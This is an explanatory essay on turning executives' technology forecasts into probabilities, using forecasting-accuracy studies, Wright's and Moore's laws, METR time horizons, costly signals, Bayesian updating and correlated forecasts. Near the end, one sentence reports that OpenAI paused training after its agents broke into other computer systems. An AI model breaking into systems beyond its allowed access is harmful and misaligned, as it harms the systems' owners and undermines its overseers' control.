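| Albright | Computers and communication | 33 years | About 80% |
| Albright | Other technology | 33 years | Under 50% |

The apparent rise in accuracy beyond 20 years probably reflects the studies' different standards. Fye and colleagues asked whether an event had happened close to the named date, while Kott and Perconti asked whether it had happened at any time up to 2020. Kott and Perconti also counted a technology as available if any developed country had a tested prototype, offered it for sale or used it experimentally. By that standard, Ford's promise of a driverless car in commercial ride-hailing by 2021 would count as correct, because Waymo had one.

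Partial credit raised the score too. Most assessors gave half marks to a prediction that a combat aircraft would use tilting rotors, although the V-22 Osprey, a military tiltrotor, had first flown in 1989. The success rate is 81% if a statement counts as correct when it scores at least 0.5, 73% if it has to score more than 0.5, and 89% if it only has to describe a promising direction for research.

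The assessors had to guess what vague forecasts meant, which left room for generous scoring. They were also judging hopes for their own field, which may have made them lenient. Kott and Perconti did remove the vaguest statements. They also made the scoring stricter by rewriting "possible, if research goes well" as "will be available", so a cautious forecaster could be marked wrong for a claim she hadn't made. But they did not penalize forecasters for missing a technology altogether.

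The difference between subjects is more reliable than the overall score, because the same assessors applied the same rules to all of them. Statements about gathering and processing information averaged 0.87, while those about weapons, vehicles and protection averaged 0.65. The gap is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.004, or 0.035 under the stricter count). Albright found a similar gap in the forecasts from 1967. He thought it arose because computers were already getting steadily better and cheaper by then, so forecasters had a trend to extend. The executives' record fits this pattern, since AI companies' predictions about code and mathematics have been more accurate than promises of fusion plants.

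### Moore's law and Wright's law

One of the most successful technology forecasts came from an executive. In 1965 Gordon Moore, the research director of the chipmaker Fairchild Semiconductor, observed that the number of components on a chip had been doubling every year. He predicted that this would continue for ten years, taking the number from about 64 to about 65,000. In 1975 Moore, by then a co-founder of Intel, slowed the predicted pace to a doubling every two years, and the industry kept roughly to that for decades.

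Moore had data, unlike most of the executives who promised driverless cars. According to Gruetzemacher and colleagues, he tracked many quantities, including cost per transistor and speed, before it became clear that the number of transistors followed a neat curve. Anyone who picks the neatest of many curves will tend to overestimate how regular progress is, so the test was whether the curve continued. The American semiconductor industry's trade association later adopted Moore's law for its official roadmap, and companies planned to keep up with it. That made the law partly a target, so its later success is weaker evidence that extrapolating trends works.

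Wright's law links cost to experience instead of time. In 1936 the aeronautical engineer Theodore Wright reported that the labour needed to build an aircraft fell by about 20% each time the total number built doubled. The general formula is

$$\text{cost} = a \times (\text{cumulative output})^{-b},$$

where *a* is the cost of the first unit and *b* sets how quickly the cost falls. If *b* is 0.322, each doubling multiplies the cost by 2^(−0.322) = 0.8.

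Suppose a company has made 1,000 sensors, each now costs $10,000, and its robotaxi will be profitable only when a sensor costs $2,000. If each doubling of cumulative output cuts the cost by 20%, a fivefold drop requires cumulative output to grow by a factor of 5^(1/0.322), or about 148, to 148,000 sensors. That takes 7.2 doublings, or about seven years if cumulative output doubles every year. An executive who promises the $2,000 sensor in three years is implicitly promising that cumulative output will grow more than fivefold every year, which a listener can compare with the company's orders.

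Nagy, Farmer and colleagues tested Wright's law and Moore's law in 2013 on 62 technologies, including chemicals, computer hardware and energy. They fitted each formula to the data available at some past date, then compared its forecasts of later costs with the actual costs. Wright's law was the most accurate of the formulas they tried, and Moore's law, in the form of a steady percentage fall in cost each year, was close behind. The two laws give the same pattern when output grows exponentially, as it tended to in their data. If cumulative output is proportional to e^(gt), Wright's law makes cost proportional to e^(−bgt), which is a steady percentage fall.

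These results probably make trend extrapolation look somewhat better than it is, because long records of cost and output exist mainly for products that succeeded. Wright's law also works only for products that somebody already makes. It could have helped forecast solar panel prices, but it can't predict when a fusion machine will first produce net electricity. To forecast capabilities, forecasters need a trend in performance, such as the chess ratings that Russell and Norvig extended in 1995. Even a crude extrapolation is hard to beat, since the typical participant in the 2022 forecasting tournament did no better than one.

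### How long a task AI can complete

The best-known performance trend in AI is METR's time horizon, which is different from the horizon of a prediction. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the length of task that an AI agent completes at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. A model with a 50% time horizon of two hours is expected to succeed half the time on tasks that take a person two hours, though the model usually finishes faster.

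METR pays skilled professionals to attempt most of the tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs the AI agent on the same tasks and fits a curve for how the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. A simple version of the curve is

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1+(t/h)^k},$$

where *t* is the human time, *h* is the 50% time horizon and *k* sets how steeply success falls. The 80% time horizon is *h* / 4^(1/*k*), a quarter of the 50% figure if *k* is 1 and a sixteenth if *k* is 0.5.

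The trend in time horizons has been regular enough to use in forecasts, but recent forecasts based on it have underestimated progress. In January 2026 the best measured model had a 50% time horizon of about five hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) explains that the long-run trend pointed to a little under 20 hours by the end of the year. She forecast 24 hours to allow for a possible acceleration. Within two months METR had estimated a newer model at about 12 hours, and she judged her forecast much too conservative.

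The estimate of 12 hours had a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had too few long tasks. By May 2026, METR warned that its tasks couldn't give reliable measurements above 16 hours. The growth rate of the time horizons is more certain than their length. ErnestScribbler (2026) redid the analysis in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by at most 10%, but a plausible systematic error in the human times could raise or lower the time horizons by a factor of 2.3.

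The same proportional growth in the time horizon can reflect different amounts of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are barely harder for AI than tasks that take two minutes. A model whose horizon grows from three minutes to 30 has therefore improved much less than one whose horizon grows from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

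The bigger problem in judging executives' claims is that METR's tasks are tidier than most jobs. They are mainly software problems with clear instructions and answers that a computer can check. METR (2026) says that time horizons are 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve looking at a computer screen, and it put one 2025 model's time horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes. In November 2026, METR added longer and more open-ended tasks in an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the evaluations useful, although the newest models were close to an acceptable standard.

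### Naam's objection

The day after METR's update, the technology writer Ramez Naam argued that forecasters should stop relying on such benchmarks, because OpenAI and Google now publish data on real work inside their companies. He estimated the best models' 80% time horizon on METR-style tasks at 26.7 hours on 1 September 2026. That was 133 times OpenAI's figure for its own research tasks (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about 9 minutes). The gap is smaller but still large when he compares the same models. He also found that OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend implied.

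His conclusion depends heavily on the 80% success rate. OpenAI published its data on 18 November, and The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) gives the success rates for two ranges of task length. The last two rows of the table are rough estimates from fitting the kind of curve METR uses to those rates, treating the tasks as 2.8 and 5.7 hours long (the midpoints of the ranges on a logarithmic scale).

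| OpenAI's internal research tasks | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% time horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| Implied 80% time horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The implied 50% time horizon grew by a factor of 2.6 in seven months, doubling about every five months, which is close to the benchmark trend. The 80% time horizon hardly grew. So OpenAI's agents got much better at long tasks without getting much more reliable at short ones. The 80% figures are less certain because they lie far outside the range of the data, but October's figure is close to the 12 minutes implied by Naam's ratio. OpenAI's researchers also changed which tasks they delegated over the period, so choosing tasks better could explain some of the improvement.

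The figures for real work might also be so low because some of the tasks that researchers delegate are impossible. If a tenth of them were, an agent would have to complete 89% of the rest to reach 80% overall. A "two-hour task" at OpenAI may also be harder than one of METR's, because METR times people who are new to a task, and a researcher who knows the project would finish the same work sooner.

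Naam is right that nobody should read a benchmark time horizon as the length of job that AI can do unsupervised, but it can still forecast the pace of progress. An executive's prediction that AI will help researchers with day-long tasks requires only that something like the 50% time horizon keep growing, while a prediction that AI will replace them also requires growth in the 80% horizon or a stricter one.

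### Costly actions

Companies that back their predictions with costly actions have a mixed record.

**Whether Tesla's cars still needed a safety driver** was a better guide to the company's progress than Elon Musk's annual dates. Tesla kept a person in the front of its Austin taxis until January 2026. Waymo began testing cars with nobody in the driver's seat on public roads near Phoenix in 2017, three years before it opened its driverless service to the public there. But the same test would have favored Cruise, which took the drivers out of its San Francisco taxis and closed about two years later. Cars without a driver may also be limited to easy streets or rely on help from remote staff.

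**Accepting liability.** In 2015 Volvo's chief executive said the company would accept full liability whenever one of its cars was driving itself. The promise would cost Volvo nothing until it sold such a car, and ten years later it still hadn't. Mercedes-Benz took responsibility for a system it did sell, starting in Germany in 2022, but at first the system worked only in motorway traffic at up to 60 km/h. The limits on the company's liability described fairly accurately what the car could do. Tesla told owners that they remained responsible while using Full Self-Driving, and this warning was a better guide to the software than its name.

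The main example of a **contract with penalties** in fusion is Helion's agreement with Microsoft. Its terms are private, so outsiders can't tell whether the penalties are large enough to outweigh the publicity Helion gained by signing.

**Capital spending** shows that a company is serious about a prediction, but not that the prediction is right. Ford committed $1 billion over five years to Argo AI in 2017, and GM spent more than $10 billion on Cruise. Both self-driving projects ended without the promised service. Spending on AI data centres is even harder to interpret, because the companies can use the same chips to serve today's customers if the predicted abilities don't arrive. Some of the money also comes from lenders and investors, who would share any loss.

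**Bets.** A person who risks $100 to win $300 should think she has at least a 25% chance of winning. The odds matter more than who wins. Before AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025, Eliezer Yudkowsky had put the chance of that happening at 16% or more, and Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, had put it at 8%. Yudkowsky did better, though he had never said the result was likely.

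An executive's refusal to bet on his own prediction can be weak evidence that he doubts it. In 2024 Gary Marcus offered to bet Musk $1 million against his prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. Musk didn't take the bet, and the prediction failed. But he could have believed the prediction and still not bet, because $1 million is trivial to him and the two men might never have agreed on what "smarter" meant.

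**Statements against interest.** As head of Waymo, John Krafcik had strong commercial reasons to say that driverless cars would soon be everywhere, but in 2018 he said it would take decades. Eight years later, his caution looks justified. However, a speaker's interest can be hard to identify. When Ford's Jim Farley said in 2022 that profitable driverless cars were a long way off, he was giving up a product that Ford had promised. But he was also explaining to investors why Ford had closed Argo AI, and a pessimistic forecast helped him justify that decision.

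A company may sacrifice much less by an action than it appears to, which makes the action weaker evidence of what the company expects. On 30 November 2026, Dario Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Smaller-scale research continued during that time, and forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, about 5% to 7% of its length. Anthropic may still lose revenue if its next product comes out later, but the delay is much weaker evidence that it expects dangerous capabilities soon than the six-week figure suggests.

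### Formal documents and interviews

An executive's company often describes the same technology in a technical report, a regulatory filing or a letter to an official. Redwood Research trusts precise claims in Anthropic's system cards (the technical reports that accompany new models) more than Amodei's remarks in interviews, because "there are more mechanisms that prevent falsehoods". In 2025, both Amodei and an Anthropic employee overstated how much of the company's code AI wrote. Redwood heard the employee say at a conference that it was 90%, which Redwood considered plainly false.

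Redwood trusts measurements of what a model does now, not forecasts, even when they appear in a system card. Formal documents help because they give people a more reliable starting point for extending a trend.

Tesla is the clearest case in their favour, since its letters to California's vehicle regulator were closer to the truth than Musk's public dates.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October, reported "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D". It also said that AI was automating some parts of the work while people remained involved. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), the company attributed the model's unusually high score to more computing power and organizational investment.

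The following month the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, gave a different impression. He described recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, as a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Faisal's *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (2026) notes that he was speaking to the *Financial Times* and did not claim that the process runs on its own.

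Both accounts may be accurate. AI could help at many stages without yet shortening the whole process, and Google released three more Gemini 4 models after Argon, so Kavukcuoglu was describing a slightly later period. But four releases in five weeks show only that Google launched products quickly, not that its research progressed faster. The October report is the better basis for a forecast because it contains a definite claim about the overall pace. Someone who heard only the interview would probably have concluded that Google's research was speeding up sharply.

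Companies can also have an incentive to understate in formal documents. If a safety report finds no acceleration, the company doesn't have to explain what it will do about one, whereas an interview with a financial newspaper is a chance to impress investors. Anthropic's public risk report of August 2026 erred on the low side, according to METR's review.

Formal documents can also leave out the most useful evidence, as METR's report on Anthropic did because of the company's redactions. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers have some idea of what is missing. It also warned that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organizations were unsure how to combine it. Naam complains that Anthropic has not published data on its internal work as detailed as OpenAI's.

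## How can a forecaster turn an executive's statement into a probability?

A forecaster can start from a base rate, adjust it for how informative the executive's statement is, and then check the result by extending the predicted timeline. The arithmetic is easy, but several inputs are guesses. Most of the examples below use OpenAI's plan to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. OpenAI describes this researcher as a system that can advance AI research under human supervision.

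| Input | Value in the examples | Measured or assumed |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of the event before hearing the statement | 20% | Assumed, unless there is a good base rate |
| How often the executive would make the statement if it were true, and if it were false | 90% and 60%, or 60% and 10% | Assumed |
| Horizon | 29 months | Measured |
| Stretch factor | 2 or 3 | Assumed, with past records as a guide |
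| Years of failed predictions | 10 or 60 | Invented here, but easy to count |
| Correlation between leaders' errors | 0.8 | Assumed for AI leaders, measured for economists |
| Chance that progress is speeding up | 30% | Assumed |

### Updating on a statement

The calculation is simplest in odds, which are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. The forecaster multiplies her odds by the likelihood ratio:

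$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \frac{P(\text{statement if true})}{P(\text{statement if false})}.$$

Suppose a forecaster gives the automated researcher a 20% chance of arriving by March 2028, or odds of 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25. She thinks the chief executive would announce that date 90% of the time if the system were coming by then and 60% of the time if it weren't. The likelihood ratio is 0.9 / 0.6 = 1.5, so his announcement raises the odds to 0.375 and the probability to 27%.

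A more cautious executive might make the same announcement 60% of the time if it were true and only 10% of the time if it were false. The ratio is 6, and the probability rises from 20% to 60%. An executive who would announce the date 90% of the time whether it was true or false would leave the probability at 20%.

Silence from a habitual optimist can be stronger evidence than his predictions. The first executive stays silent 10% of the time if the system is coming and 40% of the time if it isn't, a ratio of 0.25. His silence therefore lowers the probability from 20% to 6%, a bigger change than his announcement would have made. A delay can be even stronger evidence. If he would postpone the date 5% of the time when the project was on schedule and 40% of the time when it wasn't, a postponement would lower the probability from 20% to 3%.

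| Chance beforehand | Optimist is silent (ratio 0.25) | Optimist predicts it (1.5) | Cautious executive predicts it (6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1% | 7% | 24% |
| 20% | 6% | 27% | 60% |
| 50% | 20% | 60% | 86% |

A forecaster has to notice when an executive stops repeating a predicted date, or when a company takes one off its website, as Helion did with its 2028 date for electricity. These changes are easy to miss because journalists rarely report them.

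The ratios are the weakest part of the calculation. In principle, a forecaster could measure them by comparing projects whose executives predicted success with all similar projects. If 30% of the predicted successes arrived on time and 20% of all the projects did, the ratio would be (0.3 / 0.7) / (0.2 / 0.8), or about 1.7. But that requires a record that includes projects whose executives said nothing, which hardly anyone keeps. Without one, it is safer to try several ratios and report the range of results.

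Writing the numbers down also guards against the common error of reacting too much to weak evidence and too little to strong evidence. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) found this pattern in an experiment and in data from betting and financial markets. If the same is true of executives' statements, listeners probably make too much of the optimist's announcement and too little of the cautious executive's.

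### Stretching the date

A forecaster can also estimate a probability from how late similar predictions have been. Sam Altman gave the March 2028 date on a livestream on 28 October 2025, as Harvey (2025) reported in *Sam Altman Reveals OpenAI’s Plan to Fully Automate AI Researchers by 2028*. The date was 29 months away, so multiplying 29 months by each stretch factor gives an arrival date.

| Stretch factor | Months from October 2025 | Arrival |
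|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 26 | End of 2027 |
| 1 | 29 | March 2028 |
| 1.5 | 43.5 | June 2029 |
| 2 | 58 | August 2030 |
| 3 | 87 | January 2033 |

The factor, actual time divided by predicted time, was about 0.9 for OpenAI's research intern prediction. Benjamin Todd found that AI leaders' "six months" meant six to 18 months, which gives a factor between 1 and 3. Both figures come from predictions made less than a year ahead and may not apply to one made 29 months ahead.

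For example, if a company always finishes two years late, its six-month promises take 30 months, a factor of 5. Applying that factor to a 29-month promise would give November 2037, while adding two years would give March 2030. Elon Musk's self-driving predictions somewhat fit this pattern, with much larger factors for his one-year predictions than for his nine-year one.

The error can also go the other way. A company that promises something within months may already have most of it working, while a prediction for 2028 may depend on ideas nobody has had yet. The fact that the intern arrived on time is therefore only modest evidence about whether the researcher will. Without past predictions over similar horizons, the forecaster should use a wide range of factors.

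The forecaster also has to include censored predictions, whose events haven't happened yet. Suppose she wants the chance that a promise comes true within twice the promised time, and she finds ten comparable promises. Four came true on time, and one took 1.5 times as long as promised. Three are still unfulfilled after more than twice the promised time, and two recent ones are unfulfilled after only 1.2 times the promised time.

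The Kaplan–Meier estimator is the standard way to include promises that are too recent to judge, because it counts each promise for as long as its outcome is known. Six of the ten promises were unfulfilled when they fell due. Four were still unfulfilled after 1.2 times the promised time and have been followed past twice the promised time, and three of those four remained unfulfilled. The chance of taking more than twice the promised time is 0.6 × 0.75 = 45%, so the chance of arriving within it is 55%. Using only the five fulfilled promises would give an absurd 100%, and counting all the unfulfilled ones as failures would give 50%, although it is too early to call the two recent ones failures.

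A forecaster can sometimes estimate the factor before the event happens by measuring progress toward it. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project judged that AI was progressing at 70% to 90% of the pace in its *AI 2027* scenario. One milestone the group forecasts is an "Automated Coder", an AI so good that the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The group calculated that this would arrive in mid-2027 if progress continued at 75% of the scenario's pace, and in early 2028 at 60%.

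A slower pace also lengthens the gaps between milestones. In *AI 2027*, AI goes from fully automated coding to superintelligence during 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo calculated that at 65% of that pace, the same steps would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. Leaving aside AI's help with research, they expected progress to be even slower, because computing power and staff numbers would grow more slowly. Forecasters could check OpenAI's progress in this way if it published dated steps towards its researcher.

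A forecaster who stretches the executive's date has already used the statement, so multiplying the resulting odds by the likelihood ratio would count it twice. The two methods work better as checks on each other.

### Testing a repeated prediction

An executive who has said "next year" for ten years has given listeners a lot of evidence about himself. Suppose "next year" means a 50% chance within a year. If the chance of arrival is constant and the median wait is *m* years, the chance of waiting *T* years without success is

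$$2^{-T/m}.$$

If the median time to success is one year, the chance of ten years without success is 2⁻¹⁰, or about 0.1%. If the median is 30 years, the chance of 60 years without success is 2⁻², or 25%. Predicting success "next year" for ten years is therefore strong evidence of bad calibration. Predicting fusion is "thirty years away" for 60 years is only weak evidence, because a well-calibrated researcher could easily have been that unlucky.

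The result for "next year" holds even if each year's outcome is related to the last. A well-calibrated speaker takes the earlier failures into account before he says 50% again, so the chances still multiply. But the result depends on what he meant by "next year". If he meant only a 20% chance, ten misses in a row would happen 11% of the time. If he was stating a target, the test is weak evidence of what he believed.

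The size of the update also depends on the alternative explanation. In the table, the forecaster starts out 90% sure that the speaker is well calibrated and considers one alternative in each case.

| Repeated prediction | Chance of the failures if he is right | Alternative | Chance of the failures if the alternative is right | Chance that he is well calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Next year", for 10 years | 0.1% | A 10% chance each year | 35% | 2% |
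| "Thirty years away", for 60 years | 25% | A median wait of 100 years | 66% | 77% |

After ten failures, the speaker's date is nearly worthless, but the event may still happen. Laplace's rule of succession, a formula for estimating a chance from few cases, adds one success and one failure to the record, which gives the event a 1/12, or about 8%, chance of happening in the following year. The forecaster should then look for evidence that doesn't come from the speaker, such as the removal of safety monitors from Tesla's cars.

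### Testing revised probabilities

A forecaster can check whether someone's revisions to a stated probability are too large without knowing what prompted them. In *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, Augenblick and Rabin (2019) define the uncertainty of a probability *p* as *p*(1 − *p*), and movement as the sum of the squared changes in *p*. They prove that for a person who updates correctly, the expected movement until the answer is known equals the initial uncertainty.

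Their example is the chance of getting two heads from two coin tosses. It starts at 25%, so the initial uncertainty is 0.25 × 0.75 = 3/16. If the first coin lands heads, the probability rises to 50%, and the second toss takes it to 100% or 0%. Either way, the movement is 0.25² + 0.5² = 5/16. If the first coin lands tails, the probability drops to zero, for a movement of 0.25² = 1/16. These two cases are equally likely, so the average movement is 3/16, the same as the initial uncertainty.

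Someone who starts at 50% should have an average movement, the sum of the squared changes in their probability, of 0.25. Augenblick and Rabin prove that a person who updates correctly has at most a 5% chance of exceeding 2.07, and their simulations suggest that the true 5% cutoff is closer to 1.31. Suppose an analyst starts at 50% on whether a robotaxi service will open this year, rises to 80%, and then swings between 80% and 20% six times. Her movement is 0.09 + 6 × 0.36 = 2.25, which is above both cutoffs. With three swings it would be 1.17, which is suspicious but below both cutoffs.

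Even practised forecasters revise too much. Augenblick and Rabin examined a tournament in which more than 3,000 people forecast nearly 300 geopolitical events, and found that the forecasts moved about 20% more than they should have. People whose forecasts moved a lot on one question tended to show the same pattern on others. Prices on a large sports betting market moved about as much as they should have on average, once the researchers had removed very rapid changes that looked like trading noise. Someone who revises her forecast after every interview with a chief executive may well be revising too much.

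The test is hard to use on executives, because they usually revise dates rather than probabilities. Augenblick and Rabin show that a series of revised expected values, however erratic, can't be judged irrational without knowing how uncertain the person was. A date that jumps from 2027 to 2040 and back might be reasonable for someone who thought anything from next year to next century was possible.

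Predicted dates that only move later aren't always a mistake. Someone who thinks fusion has the same chance of arriving each year, with a median wait of 30 years, has to move her median date one year later for every year that passes without it. The longer this continues relative to the wait she stated, the stronger the evidence that her estimate is wrong. The formula for repeated predictions measures this.

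The AI Futures Project's revisions are easier to judge because it publishes its reasons. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. The group also gives probabilities for fixed dates. According to the group, in August 2026 its model gave about a 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 with the settings of one member, Brendan Halstead. He lowered this to 60% because the model's forecast seemed overconfident. Anyone who collects a few years of such figures will be able to run the test on them.

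### When several leaders agree

If five heads of AI companies all expect automated researchers by 2028, they don't provide five separate pieces of evidence. They see similar results, hire from one another and read one another's predictions. If all their estimates are equally accurate and any two leaders' errors have a correlation of ρ, then *n* leaders are worth

$$\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. For five leaders and a correlation of 0.8, this is 5 / 4.2, or about 1.2. Adding more leaders barely helps, because the total can never exceed 1 / 0.8 = 1.25.

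Nobody seems to have measured the correlation between AI leaders' forecast errors, but 0.8 is realistic for people who forecast the same economy. *On the Wisdom of Crowds (of Economists)* (Diebold, Mora and Shin, 2025) found correlations of 0.80 to 0.84 for economic growth and 0.58 to 0.65 for inflation in a survey of US professional forecasters that began in 1968. Averaging five forecasters cut the typical squared error by about 13% to 16% for growth and 28% to 34% for inflation, and adding more than five to ten reduced it little further. *Question the Consensus of Experts*, by Gaba, cites an average correlation of 0.6 for managers' sales forecasts.

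If each leader's statement has a likelihood ratio of 1.5, treating the five statements as independent gives a combined ratio of 1.5⁵ = 7.6 and raises a 20% chance to 65%. Counting them as 1.2 independent statements gives a ratio of about 1.6 and a chance of 29%, barely more than the 27% that one statement would give. This correction is a rule of thumb, because the formula describes averages of numerical estimates and not yes-or-no statements, but 29% and 65% are far enough apart that even a rough correction is useful.

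Executives at different companies may make the same mistakes, even if each is usually right. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested AI models that judged which of two answers was better. Five small models, each prompted in two ways, served as ten judges. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.21, so the ten gave about as much information as 3.5 independent judges. Three leading models from different companies were right more than 90% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so they gave only as much information as 1.4 independent judges. Combining strong and weak models gave more independent information, though on one of the two tests the three leading models were still slightly more accurate as a group. Similarly, a forecaster who has heard from three AI company leaders would probably learn more from a good outside source than from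 a fourth leader.

Using past correlations to calculate the ideal weight for each source can produce very inaccurate forecasts. Clemen and Winkler (1986), in *Combining Economic Forecasts*, tested this method on four economic models whose errors had correlations of 0.82 to 0.96. In one case the models forecast growth of between 3.3% and 8.5%, and the actual figure was 6.8%. The calculated weights, estimated from only five past forecasts, produced a forecast of −9.0%. A simple average did much better overall. So it makes sense to average the leaders' dates and use the correlation only to decide how much confidence to place in the average.

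One person can also produce several answers that agree. The AI Futures Project used three methods to estimate when the Automated Coder would arrive, one based on the length of coding tasks AI can do, one on AI companies' revenue, and one on how much AI speeds up programmers. All three gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident. The methods used different data, but the same few people chose the settings for all three, and the group admits that they may have unconsciously favored values that confirmed their views.

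### What if progress speeds up?

A serious objection to this discounting is that it fails when accuracy matters most. A stretch factor reflects the pace of past progress, so if progress speeds up, the stretched date will be too late. Todd says this happened to him. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether AI's recent speedup would last, so many of his forecasts assumed a pace halfway between the old trend and the new one. Those forecasts were too slow because AI kept to the faster trend.

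In November 2026, a group of forecasters moved their predictions earlier after METR estimated that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed, with anything from 1.3 to 3 times plausible. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that this put AI's contribution to the speed-up five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. Even Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress of the group, had previously given a 50% chance that AI able to replace the best human researchers would arrive before 2029. Now all of them think it will probably arrive in 2027. If they are right, OpenAI's March 2028 date is already too late, and a forecaster who moves it later will be less accurate.

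A forecaster can adjust the estimated date for a measured change of pace. A stretch factor of 2 puts the arrival of the automated researcher in August 2030, about 45 months after 5 December 2026. If progress from that December date is 1.3 times as fast as the estimate assumed, the remaining work takes about 35 months and ends in October 2029. At twice the assumed pace it ends in October 2028, and at three times the pace it ends in March 2028, the month OpenAI predicted.

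This adjustment needs care because METR's estimate is for Anthropic, not OpenAI, and for well-specified tasks, while a researcher also has to decide which questions are worth asking. If the stretch factor came from a period when progress was already fast, applying the whole speed-up would count some of it twice. The evidence of acceleration should come from measurements, because an executive's claim that progress is speeding up is another statement with its own likelihood ratio.

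A forecaster who is unsure whether progress is speeding up can make one forecast for each case and weight them. All the percentages below are assumptions, including the weights of 70% on the usual pace and 30% on acceleration.

| Automated researcher arrives by | At the usual pace | If progress is accelerating | Weighted forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2027 | 3% | 25% | 10% |
| March 2028 | 10% | 50% | 22% |
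| August 2030 | 50% | 90% | 62% |
| January 2033 | 75% | 95% | 81% |

The weighted forecast gives a 10% chance that the researcher arrives more than six months early, compared with 3% if the forecaster had considered only the usual pace. Keeping some probability on early arrival worsens her score slightly if it doesn't happen and improves it a lot if it does. Todd, for example, gave only a 7% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem by the end of 2027. If mathematicians confirm the September 2026 result, he will get a poor log score of 2.7 (lower is better), but he would have gotten 4.6 if he had said 1%.

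She can update the weights as evidence comes in. Suppose OpenAI publishes data that are three times as likely if its progress is accelerating as if it isn't. The weight on acceleration rises from 30% to 56%, and the chance of an automated researcher by March 2028 rises from 22% to about 33%. If the data are instead three times as likely when progress isn't accelerating, the weight falls to 12.5% and the chance to 15%.

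A company might also slow down on purpose. The AI Futures Project's forecasts assume that AI companies go as fast as the technology allows, but OpenAI could miss its date because it chooses to pause or a government forces it to. In the summer of 2026 OpenAI stopped one kind of training on its newest models for two weeks after its agents broke into other computer systems, and it says it will slow or stop development again if the risk becomes unacceptable. If a forecaster thinks there is a 60% chance of an automated researcher by March 2028 if development runs at full speed, and a 20% chance that a long pause would delay it past that date, her forecast should be 0.6 × 0.8 = 48%.
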